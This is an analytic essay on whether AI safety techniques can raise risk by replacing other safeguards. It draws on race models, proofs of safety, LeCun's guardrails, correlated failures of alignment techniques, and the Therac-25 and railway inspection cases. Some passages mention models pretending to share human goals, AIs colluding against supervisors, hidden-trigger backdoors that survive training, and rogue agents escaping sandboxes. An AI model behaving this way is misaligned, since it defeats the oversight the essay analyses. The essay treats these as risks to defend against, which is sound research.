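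*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines the effect of cheaper computing power on a race between companies. Each company buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize of 1 and the others receive nothing, but if a disaster occurs, the prize is cancelled and every company loses a fixed amount.

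In the model, a company's performance is proportional to X^β, where X is the computing power it devotes to performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to Y^α/p^θ, where Y is the computing power it devotes to safety and p is its performance. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If the company multiplies both X and Y by c, its odds are multiplied by c^(α − θβ).

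Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the company quadruples all its computing power. With θ = 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster halve, so a 90% chance of safety falls to about 82%. With θ = 0.5, the odds improve by about 40% and the chance rises to about 93%. For identical companies in competition, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power reduces safety exactly when θ exceeds α/β, which is 1 in this example. They assume that safety improves with computing power roughly as performance does, but acknowledge that there is much less research on how safety scales.

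A government might instead subsidise one careful company. Jensen and colleagues find that this can backfire if the company is only slightly more careful than its rivals, because it can spend the extra computing power on performance as well as safety. A very large subsidy works, because rivals can no longer compete and the company can concentrate on safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. If the model is right, a technique that lowers the shared risk could restart a race that firms had stopped out of fear.

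*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified game responded to their opponent's previous choices, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. The game cannot show how large the effect would be at a company, but it suggests that a safety technique may affect a leader differently from a rival trying to catch up.

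A 2026 forum post takes the idea of unequal effects further and argues that technical safety research can raise risk if governments do not enforce its results. Cautious companies would adopt the new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones would ignore them, pull ahead and attract more investment. The leading company would then be more reckless than it would have been without the research. The author considers the claim that caution slows a company down to be perhaps the weakest premise. The claim is plausible for a long series of tests before release, but much less so for a cheap technique that also makes the product more reliable. In Trammell's argument, by contrast, safety work lets the company that uses it move faster. A given technique is unlikely to both slow down and speed up the same company.

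### Postponing failure until systems are more powerful

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone becomes reckless. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a minor injury into a fatal one.

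Applied to AI, the argument has three main premises. A serious failwill eventually occur, it will probably do more damage if the system is more powerful, and safety measures delay it until the system is more powerful. If all three are true, safety measures make the expected outcome worse. Cappelen and colleagues exclude from the argument precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which do not obviously make the instruments more dangerous over time. They present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

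A simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on its first premise. Suppose a system's power grows by one unit a year, starting at 1, and the damage from its first failure equals its power at the time. It has a 50% chance of failing each year without a safety measure and a 25% chance with one. The danger may end after some number of years, because people stop building more powerful systems or learn to make them reliable.

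| When the danger ends | Expected damage without the measure | Expected damage with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 1.38 | 1.05 |
| After 4 years | 1.63 | 1.47 |
| After 5 years | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Never | 2.00 | 4.00 |

If the danger never ends, failure is certain and the safety measure doubles the expected damage. If the danger ends within four years, the measure helps, because there is a good chance that the system never fails.

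Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. The optimist rejects the first premise and expects safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues respond that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, that each step towards perfection is harder than the last, and that even a brief lapse could be disastrous once systems are powerful enough. Whether this answers the optimist depends on whether reliability has a limit. If the yearly chance of failure starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of ever failing is only about 19%, but if it never falls below 1%, failure is certain in the long run unless people stop running such systems.

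Mitigation means limiting the damage when a failure happens. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the rock could help the climber, even though she would climb higher, because she could grab them as she fell. They doubt that mitigation could contain a very powerful AI system, because it relies on the same fallible people and some harm is irreversible. These are reasons to expect less from mitigation, but not to withhold it. Cappelen and colleagues add that mitigation could make things worse by delaying the failure. This is the chalk argument again, and it still assumes that failure is certain.

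The holist considers what happens after the first failure. One version of the argument is that people learn from a serious accident and prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. But this treats the climbs as independent, and the holist's point is that a fall changes the next climb. Their better answer is that organisations apply lessons slowly, though this would only weaken the effect of learning. Another version is that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can predict those benefits with enough confidence to gamble on them.

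Cappelen and colleagues concede more to a third version. In it, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it means the first successful attack destroys a town instead of a village, but saving it is still obviously right. They agree, but reply that AI may be different because an early disaster could prompt precautions that prevent a later one. Their argument therefore depends on early failures slowing or redirecting development. If developers would carry on regardless, a safety measure that prevents an early disaster simply saves lives.

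### Whether developers are holding back

Trammell's model and the tradeoff model both apply only to developers that are holding something back because of risk. A company that already releases the most capable system it can build to everyone who will pay has no riskier option when it gets a new safeguard, so safety work reduces risk with no offsetting increase. When Trammell published his model, he thought safety concerns did little to constrain developers, but he expected this to change as systems became more dangerous and more valuable.

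Some safety research can increase restraint. If an evaluation shows that a model is more dangerous than its developer believed, the developer has a reason to limit its release. Risk compensation is therefore less of a concern for research that informs decisions about risk than for techniques that make a powerful system safe enough to sell.

The pauses of 2026 suggest that AI developers now show some restraint. Anthropic described pausing some of its higher-risk training for several weeks in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). Both companies held back training they wanted to do because of risk, which a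 developer at its limit would not do.

It is less clear how much developers are holding back. If a developer would pause for only a few weeks, a better safeguard can't bring the release forward by much, but it could make a much larger difference if the developer would otherwise keep its best model private for years. Competition may also lead developers to hold back less. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

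OpenAI's condition for resuming also means that new safeguards would end the pause. That policy is reasonable if the safeguards reduce the danger enough, but a paused developer is in the same position as the developer in the first row of Trammell's table, where a little more safety work leads to a release and the chance of survival falls below 100%. If OpenAI resumes the same training under better controls, the remaining risk should be compared with the risk of staying paused. If it also uses the new controls to justify a more capable model or wider access, the extra exposure counts against those controls too.

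## Whether one technique can be enough

In the models in the last two sections, every technique sometimes fails. If one technique could guarantee safety, a developer could drop the other safeguards without adding risk. The strongest claims of such a guarantee concern systems that don't exist yet. Some researchers want programs that carry a mathematical proof of their own safety, and others want AI whose objectives include safety rules it cannot override.

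### Proofs of safety

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that building AI that is proven to meet its requirements is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people.

Under their plan, people write a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. An AI then produces a program together with a proof that the program meets the specification. Secure hardware checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one can take an enormous search, and Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker only 300 lines long. People would have to trust the specification, the checker and the hardware, but they would not have to trust the AI that wrote the program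 or even understand its proof.

Neural networks, the software behind today's chatbots, are probably too messy to verify this way. Tegmark and Omohundro expect developers to use them mainly to discover knowledge and algorithms, which other tools would turn into ordinary code. They also want the same checks in chip factories, drones and DNA synthesis machines. If a terrorist group tried to make and spread a virus, the design software, the DNA machine and the drones would each need a proof of safety before running.

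They base their argument that only proof is enough on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they infer that if a safety property cannot be proved, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful hostile AI may find. They don't accept testing as a substitute for proof, because tests can reveal problems but cannot show that none remain.

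The theorem applies only to what the axioms describe, and the axioms may leave out features of real computers. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves mention an attack in which a rare instruction charges a hidden capacitor on a chip and eventually opens a backdoor. A proof that covered only the chip's intended logic would miss it. The specification can also be inadequate. One of their examples of an easy specification is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. An attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials and can get in even though the proof holds.

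Critics focus on this gap between the proof and the real world. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that a proof only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model of the world is accurate enough. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories, though ordinary security failures, such as a stolen password, are a more immediate concern. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* advises extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

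Tegmark and Omohundro accept part of this. They list bounding the errors in physical models as a problem for future research. They answer the objection that nobody can yet formally specify "Don't harm humans" by arguing that easier specifications, such as those for cybersecurity, would already bring large benefits. Omohundro has conceded that verifying the inside of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is unlikely to be practical. He proposes instead to verify "gatekeepers" that sit between the network and its actions in the world.

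These replies make the technique more practical but reduce what it guarantees. A verified gatekeeper on a DNA machine could reject every sequence on a list of known dangers. A new virus that is not on the list would pass, unless someone had formally defined what makes DNA harmful to people. Dung and Mai add that developers may not use a provably safe system if it performs worse than its rivals. Tegmark and Omohundro's remedy is a global standard that all powerful hardware must enforce, so their technique also needs regulators and international agreement.

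Suppose a proof rules out every failure that its model covers, but 2% of attacks exploit something the model or the specification leaves out. If a separate monitoring team catches 90% of those, 0.2% of attacks succeed. If the developer disbands the team because the system is "proven safe", the success rate rises to 2%, and a more rigorous proof of the same specification would not lower it.

### Safety rules inside the objective

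Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wants to put safety rules into the objectives that an AI system pursues. He calls these rules guardrail objectives, and claimed in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), that they can make AI systems "safe by construction".

LeCun begins his case by criticizing language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct only 37% of the time. LeCun concludes that these models can't be made reliable without a major redesign. However, the formula applies only if the error rate is constant and the model never recovers from a mistake, so it underestimates the reliability of a model that checks and corrects its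 own work.

LeCun wants AI to plan its actions with a world model. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) explains that a world model takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. The system uses these predictions to search for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. Part of the cost measures how far the outcome is from the user's goal. The rest comes from guardrails, which LeCun describes as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". They apply to every predicted state, so a plan that does harm halfway through gets a high cost even if it ends well. According to Crest Africa, one of his examples is "don't run people over".

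Suppose a delivery robot gives each route one penalty point per minute, plus 1,000 points multiplied by the predicted chance of hitting someone. A 10-minute route with a 1% chance of a collision gets 20 points, and a 15-minute route with a 0.1% chance gets 16, so the robot takes the slower route. If its world model wrongly predicts a 0.3% chance on the short route, that route gets only 13 points and the robot takes it. The chance of hitting someone is then ten times higher, even though nobody has tampered with the guardrail.

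Searching for the fastest plan can make rare prediction errors much more serious. Suppose the robot compares 1,000 plans, 10 of which are faster than the rest but dangerous, and its world model correctly predicts the danger in 9 of those 10. The last one looks both fast and safe, so the robot chooses it, and detecting the other nine does not prevent the accident.

LeCun's design also requires world models to ignore details they cannot predict, much as the gas laws ignore the motion of individual molecules. This makes planning feasible, but if the model leaves out a detail that matters for safety, the guardrails cannot take it into account.

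LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models and learning the modules that calculate costs among the problems to solve. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that his design could produce controllable AI only if researchers solve a hard problem centred on one of those modules, the intrinsic cost module. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, LeCun proposes cost terms for safety but does not specify them.

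He says researchers will get the objectives right by trial and error, with tests in sandboxes (isolated test environments). He compares setting objectives to making laws, which societies have long done for people and powerful organisations. The comparison is a good reason to think imperfect rules can be useful. But laws also depend on courts, police and later amendments, and trial and error works only if people survive the errors and notice them.

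LeCun's method also requires secure sandboxes. Constantin (2026), in *I think he's completely deluded*, reports that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes for recent incidents with rogue AI agents. If LeCun is right, developers who follow his method will depend on a separate safeguard that has recently failed. Built-in guardrails also cannot stop someone from building an AI with harmful objectives, and for that case LeCun relies on "the Good Guys' AI police". So even by his own account, built-in guardrails need other safeguards.

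LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to develop world models, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). In its announcement, reposted in Conffab's *AMI Labs Real World Real Intelligence*, the company promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails". In June 2026, LeCun still described human-level intelligence from this approach as a possibility, so nobody can yet test the guardrails in the kind of system he has in mind.

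### Two safeguards with one weakness

A developer could use both ideas, with guardrails inside the system and a verified gatekeeper outside it. But if both rely on the same definition of harm, anything the definition leaves out will get past both, so the combination provides less defence in depth than it appears to. The same problem applies to Tegmark and Omohundro's chain of proof-checking machines, which could all rely on one mistaken assumption about what is safe for humans.

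Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of harmful requests, or 10,000 out of a million. If they fail independently, 100 requests (0.01%) get past both. Now suppose that 10% of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, such as a language that neither handles well. That cause lets 1,000 requests past both. Each safeguard's other 9,000 failures are independent and overlap on about 81 requests. A total of 1,081 requests (about 0.11%) then get past both, about eleven times as many as if all the failures were independent.

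Fixing the shared cause would then stop 1,000 of the 1,081 requests that get through both safeguards. Eliminating every other failure would stop only 81, and adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would stop only about 80.

Overlap also determines how much protection the developer loses by dropping one of the two safeguards:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Requests past both safeguards, per million | Requests past one safeguard alone, per million | Increase from dropping one |
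|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 10% | 1,081 | 10,000 | 9 times |
| 50% | 5,025 | 10,000 | 2 times |
| All | 10,000 | 10,000 | No increase |

Dropping a safeguard adds little risk if it fails in the same cases as the technique that remains, but a lot of risk otherwise. Some overlap does not make a safeguard redundant. If 10% of failures are shared, the second safeguard still stops 89% of the requests that the first one misses.

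A developer may be tempted to assume that safeguards fail independently when arguing that a system is safe enough to release, and that their failures overlap completely when it wants to drop one. If the true overlap is 10%, assuming independence understates the risk by a factor of eleven, and assuming complete overlap hides a ninefold increase in risk from dropping the safeguard. Using the same estimate of overlap for both decisions would prevent the developer from choosing whichever assumption suits it. The estimate matters only for safeguards on the same failure route.

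### Which alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses among seven alignment techniques, which are methods of making AI systems behave as people intend. Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies now train models. In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Training on AI feedback replaces some or all of those ratings with another model's ratings, which are based on written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

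The other four are less alike. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, and developers then train a stronger AI on the combined result.

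Dung and Mai compared these techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. A technique may go unused because it makes a system much less useful. AI capabilities may increase suddenly or to an extreme degree. A model may learn early in training to pretend that it shares human goals, or several AIs may collude against their supervisors. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may cause bad behaviour in many other areas, which is called emergent misalignment. Judging work may be no easier than doing it. Finally, a model may behave well in training but dangerously in new situations.

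In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable to the condition.

| Technique | High cost | Capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard-to-judge work | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
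| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

They reached these verdicts by reasoning from published research. For example, human feedback is vulnerable to large capability gains because people cannot reliably rate statements they cannot check, but it is not vulnerable to collusion between AIs, because people provide the ratings.

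The three techniques that fit easily into current training share almost all their weaknesses, and Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on them carries high risk. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical rows in the table. If the table is right, a developer using both could drop one without becoming vulnerable to any more of the listed conditions. Dropping representation engineering would be a greater loss, because it also requires few extra resources and works under four conditions in which AI feedback fails.

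Dung and Mai would often give research priority to a technique that fails more often but in different cases from existing safeguards. In the earlier example, the first safeguard misses 1% of requests. If a second safeguard also misses 1% but shares half its failures with the first, 5,025 requests per million get past both. If the second instead misses 5%, independently of the first, only 500 per million get past both.

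Dung and Mai see particular promise in combining debate with representation engineering, if the two prove compatible, because at least one of them withstands almost every condition on the list. The exception is dangerous behaviour in new situations, and every technique in the table except Scientist AI is vulnerable to it. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses, but their cost makes private companies unlikely to adopt them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to try them.

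### Judging overlap without measuring it

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and some of their verdicts differ between the text and the table. In the text, they warn that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark it as prone to neither. For Scientist AI, they treat capability gains as a weakness in the text but mark them as unclear in the table.

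Even a correct "yes" in the table doesn't show how likely two techniques are to fail together. Suppose a dangerous condition arises 5% of the time, and two techniques fail only when it does. If the condition always defeats both, they fail together 5% of the time. If it has an independent 20% chance of defeating each one, they fail together 0.2% of the time. Both pairs would get the same marks in the table, although one fails together 25 times as often as the other.

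An argument also can't cover causes that no one has thought of. Dung and Mai note that all safety techniques depend on fallible people and physical devices, but their table has no column for a mistake by the same engineering team or a fault in the same hardware. Two techniques with entirely different rows could still fail together because of such a mistake or fault.

A developer can measure how much two filters' failures overlap by running both on the same harmful requests. If each misses 1% of 10,000 test requests, about 1 request will get past both if their failures are independent, about 11 if a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, and 100 if the failures overlap completely. The test may still understate the overlap in real use, because attackers look for requests that defeat both filters, and a random sample may contain few of those.

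Alignment techniques are harder to test in this way, especially against behaviour that may appear only in future models. However, Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard methods, including human feedback, together failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. The experiment shows that all three can fail on the same problem, but it does not measure how often this happens.

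When a developer has to decide whether to drop a safeguard but hasn't measured the overlap, overestimating the overlap can be a much worse mistake than underestimating it, just as overrating a technique was worse than underrating it in the spending model.

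## Engineering cases: radiation machines and railway inspection

Two engineering cases show what can happen when a new technique replaces an older safeguard. In the 1980s, a manufacturer of radiation machines replaced hardware protection with software, and six patients received massive overdoses. American railways are now replacing some human track inspections with automated measurement, in a trial that has just begun.

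### How the Therac-25 lost its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a machine for treating cancer with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) released the commercial version in late 1982, and eleven went into use, five in the United States and six in Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history from lawsuits and the files of regulators in both countries.

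For shallow tumours, the machine sent electrons directly into the patient, using magnets to spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a target that turned the electrons into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter then absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. Its third position put a mirror there, so that the operator could aim with ordinary light while the beam was off. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

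An interlock is a device that stops a machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL's earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. If they detected a problem, the beam could not turn on, regardless of the computer's commands. The machine could work without a computer, and its software mainly added convenience.

AECL designed the Therac-25 around a computer and replaced many of the hardware interlocks with software checks. The same computer moved the turntable and checked its position, so one software flaw could both create a dangerous state and prevent its detection. Leveson and Turner wrote that such choices were becoming more common because companies either thought hardware backups weren't worth the expense or trusted software more than hardware.

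### A risk analysis that left out software errors

In March 1983, AECL drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the events that could cause it and gives each a probability. AECL excluded any programming errors that remained after testing. It assumed that software does not wear out and that computer errors come from faulty hardware or random disturbances. Without justifying either number, it put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and the chance that it would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹.

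As in the spending model described earlier, anyone who believed those numbers would have seen little reason to pay for interlocks. But the machine was already on the market by March 1983, so this analysis cannot have persuaded AECL to leave them out and could only make that earlier decision look sound.

One person had written the software over several years, with very little documentation, starting from code for an older machine. AECL's quality assurance manager told hospitals that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL had run the complete machine a good deal but had apparently done little testing of the software itself.

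### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those who receive it, although a small area can tolerate more.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Patient lost a breast and the use of an arm |
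| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; patient died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Patient needed skin grafts and survived |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Patient became partly paralysed and died five months later |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Patient died three weeks later |
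| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Patient, already terminally ill, died in April of complications from the overdose |

In Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed a key to proceed each time it stopped, until it shut down fully after the fifth pause. This was standard practice, because the machine often stopped for harmless reasons. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her training had led her to believe the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

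AECL blamed the Hamilton accident on a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It modified the switch system and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The hospital in Yakima later cited that claim to explain why its staff had not suspected the machine after the first overdose there. Canadian regulators and a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had asked for an independent device to check the turntable, but AECL did not install one at the time.

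The cause of the Tyler accidents became clear only because the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, investigated with the operator. She had typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction that she completed within that time. The turntable then moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. Hager had to practise typing quickly enough to trigger the fault, and AECL's engineers failed to reproduce it until he explained that the correction had to be typed quickly.

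The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. The software checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. The counter rose by one on each pass through a loop, but it could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command exactly then, so the software skipped the check and turned on the full beam with the mirror in its path. Investigators never established which software faults, if any, caused the first three accidents.

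### The same fault in the older machine

At the University of Chicago, physicist Frank Borger had noticed that a Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. After hearing about Tyler, he experimented and found that the students' unusual ways of correcting entries were triggering the same programming error. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

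This is close to a controlled comparison, because the same error killed two patients on a machine without the interlocks but only blew fuses on a machine with them. The comparison covers only one of the two known faults, and the machines differed in other ways, but it is strong evidence that the interlocks would have prevented the Tyler deaths.

The interlocks had also made the software look safer than it was. Suppose software creates a dangerous state once in 10,000 treatments, and an interlock stops all but one in 1,000 of those. Hospitals would see one overdose in ten million treatments with the interlock, and one in 10,000 without it. A technique's accident record can therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform without the safeguards around it.

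AECL first responded to the Tyler overdoses with a letter asking hospitals to disable the key used to correct entries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter explained neither the defect nor the danger. After the second Yakima overdose, the FDA concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe and asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatments until AECL had fixed the machine. The eventual changes included an independent turntable check and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. A clinic in Vancouver had already added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant.

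Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any accident on a single cause. They also criticise AECL's programming, its cryptic error messages and its failure to follow up reports of injuries. Better software might have prevented these accidents even without hardware interlocks, but AECL had no good evidence that its software was reliable enough to be the only safeguard. Restoring hardware backups doesn't always make them independent of software. *The Therac-25*, a review Leveson wrote thirty years later, observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

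### Automated inspection on American railways

US rules dating from 1971 generally require railways to inspect busy track by eye twice a week. Inspectors walk the line or ride slowly along it and look for cracks, loose parts and worn ties, the beams that support the rails. Automated track inspection uses sensors on a moving train to measure the track's geometry, such as its alignment and the distance between the rails. According to FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*, automated inspection can detect tiny deviations that people might miss, and it measures the track under the weight of a loaded train.

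Railways could already add this technology to their normal inspections, but they wanted permission to inspect by eye less often in return for using it. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2025) traces the dispute to 2018, when it approved test programmes at the largest freight railways. In 2021, it granted BNSF, one of these railways, a waiver to extend its programme to more routes. It refused Norfolk Southern a similar waiver in 2022 and later ended the other tests. An advisory group met 11 times to discuss the results and closed in March 2024 without reaching agreement.

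The tests provided less evidence about replacing visual inspections than their number suggests, because several railways never reduced those inspections below the legal minimum. Those railways' results could show what automated inspection adds, but not what happens when people inspect less. The FRA concluded that the programmes had demonstrated the technology's potential safety benefits and that a fuller assessment would need wider use.

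The FRA also refused requests from BNSF, Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern to expand their existing programmes, and it proposed a rule to ensure that automation did not eliminate jobs, according to FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks*. In April 2025, the industry's trade group, the Association of American Railroads (AAR), made a new request to cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month, with automated measurement once a month.

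### What the industry's figures cover

The AAR says that automated inspection has reduced geometry defects by 90% in some cases. Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *automated track inspection goes national*, which supports the technology, reports that some pilot programmes found more than ten times as many defects as visual inspection. According to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, the railways argue that extended tests by BNSF and Norfolk Southern improved safety even with visual inspections cut to twice a month.

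These claims matter because finding defects early can prevent derailments. But the 90% figure covers only track geometry, and a count of extra defects doesn't show how many were dangerous. Track inspectors told the FRA that experienced people are especially valuable at switches, where trains move from one track to another. Other critics say automated systems miss surface faults and vegetation problems.

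As an example with invented figures, suppose a stretch of track develops 100 dangerous defects, half of them in its geometry. Each of the two weekly visual inspections independently catches half the defects of either kind. The automated system catches 90% of geometry defects and no others.

| Inspection | Geometry defects missed | Other defects missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two visual | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
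| One visual and automated | 2.5 | 25 | 27.5 |
| Two visual and automated | 1.25 | 12.5 | 13.75 |

Replacing one visual inspection cuts missed geometry defects by 80% but increases the total number of missed defects. If 70 of the 100 defects were in the geometry, the same replacement would reduce the total missed from 25 to 18.5. With these detection rates, the replacement improves safety only if geometry accounts for more than about 56% of dangerous defects. Adding the new inspection while keeping both visual ones is safest with either mix, but costs the most.

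Even so, the railways have reasons to want fewer visual inspections. Inspectors risk injury on the track, and companies say they could send inspectors to places with more serious problems. Inspectors can also miss defects. After a passenger train derailed in Joplin, Montana, in 2021, killing three people, federal investigators found that a company inspector had probably missed defects because of his workload, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety after shocking number of accidents*. Fewer routine inspections might give inspectors more time for difficult sections, but the workload would remain if companies responded by employing fewer inspectors.

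Opponents of the request mostly supported the technology. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), senators wrote that automated inspection works and has existed since the 1970s. They objected to letting railways loosen inspection and repair rules in exchange for using it.

### A partial replacement with a way back

In December 2025, the FRA granted a five-year waiver that allowed less than the AAR had requested. Railways may cut visual inspections from twice to once a week if they measure the track's geometry at least monthly. They must keep geometry defects at or below 2 per 100 miles tested, and severe ones at or below 0.1. A railway that exceeds either limit must return to the normal inspection schedule the following week and stay on it until it meets both limits again.

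The Federal Railroad Administration also rejected the AAR's proposal to allow up to 72 hours for dealing with defects. Railways must protect trains from severe defects as soon as a qualified employee confirms them, and from other defects within 24 hours. They must also report every derailment on the affected lines and how much they have reduced visual inspections. The last requirement corrects a weakness of the earlier tests, since results from a railway that kept inspecting twice a week cannot show that one inspection a week is enough.

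The automatic return to normal inspections depends only on track geometry, so an increase in cracked rails or faulty switches would not trigger it. Railways may also halve visual inspections on crossover tracks, where the waiver doesn't require automated measurement. The FRA can suspend the waiver if track problems cause derailments or if its own inspectors find conditions very different from those a railway reports, but someone has to notice the problem and decide to act.

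Officials presented the decision as an addition to existing safeguards. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025), Duffy said that the technology would "complement" visual inspections. It complements the visual inspections that remain, but it replaces up to half of the original ones, and the FRA's decision letter refers to "partial substitution".

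CSX planned to start using the waiver on 1 July 2026 across more than 3,000 miles of route. The waiver began to cover Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, on 2 August, according to Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). Four trains had derailed just west of the city during the year, but the company said inspection there was not automated. If so, those derailments are not evidence against the replacement.

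The industry's recent safety record is not evidence for it either. FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included* quotes the AAR's president as saying that accidents caused by track fell to a historic low in 2025, but the new waiver had not yet taken effect, and most railways still had to carry out the full number of visual inspections. A House committee approved a bill in May 2026 that would strengthen inspections, so Congress may change the rules before the trial ends.

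### What the cases imply for AI

AECL's software checks and the old interlocks protected against the same overdose, so reliable software could in principle have made some interlocks unnecessary. Railways have to guard against several kinds of failure, and better detection of bad track geometry is no reason to inspect less often for broken parts. An AI developer that drops a safeguard can overestimate how well the new technique works, as AECL did, or overlook other problems that the old safeguard caught.

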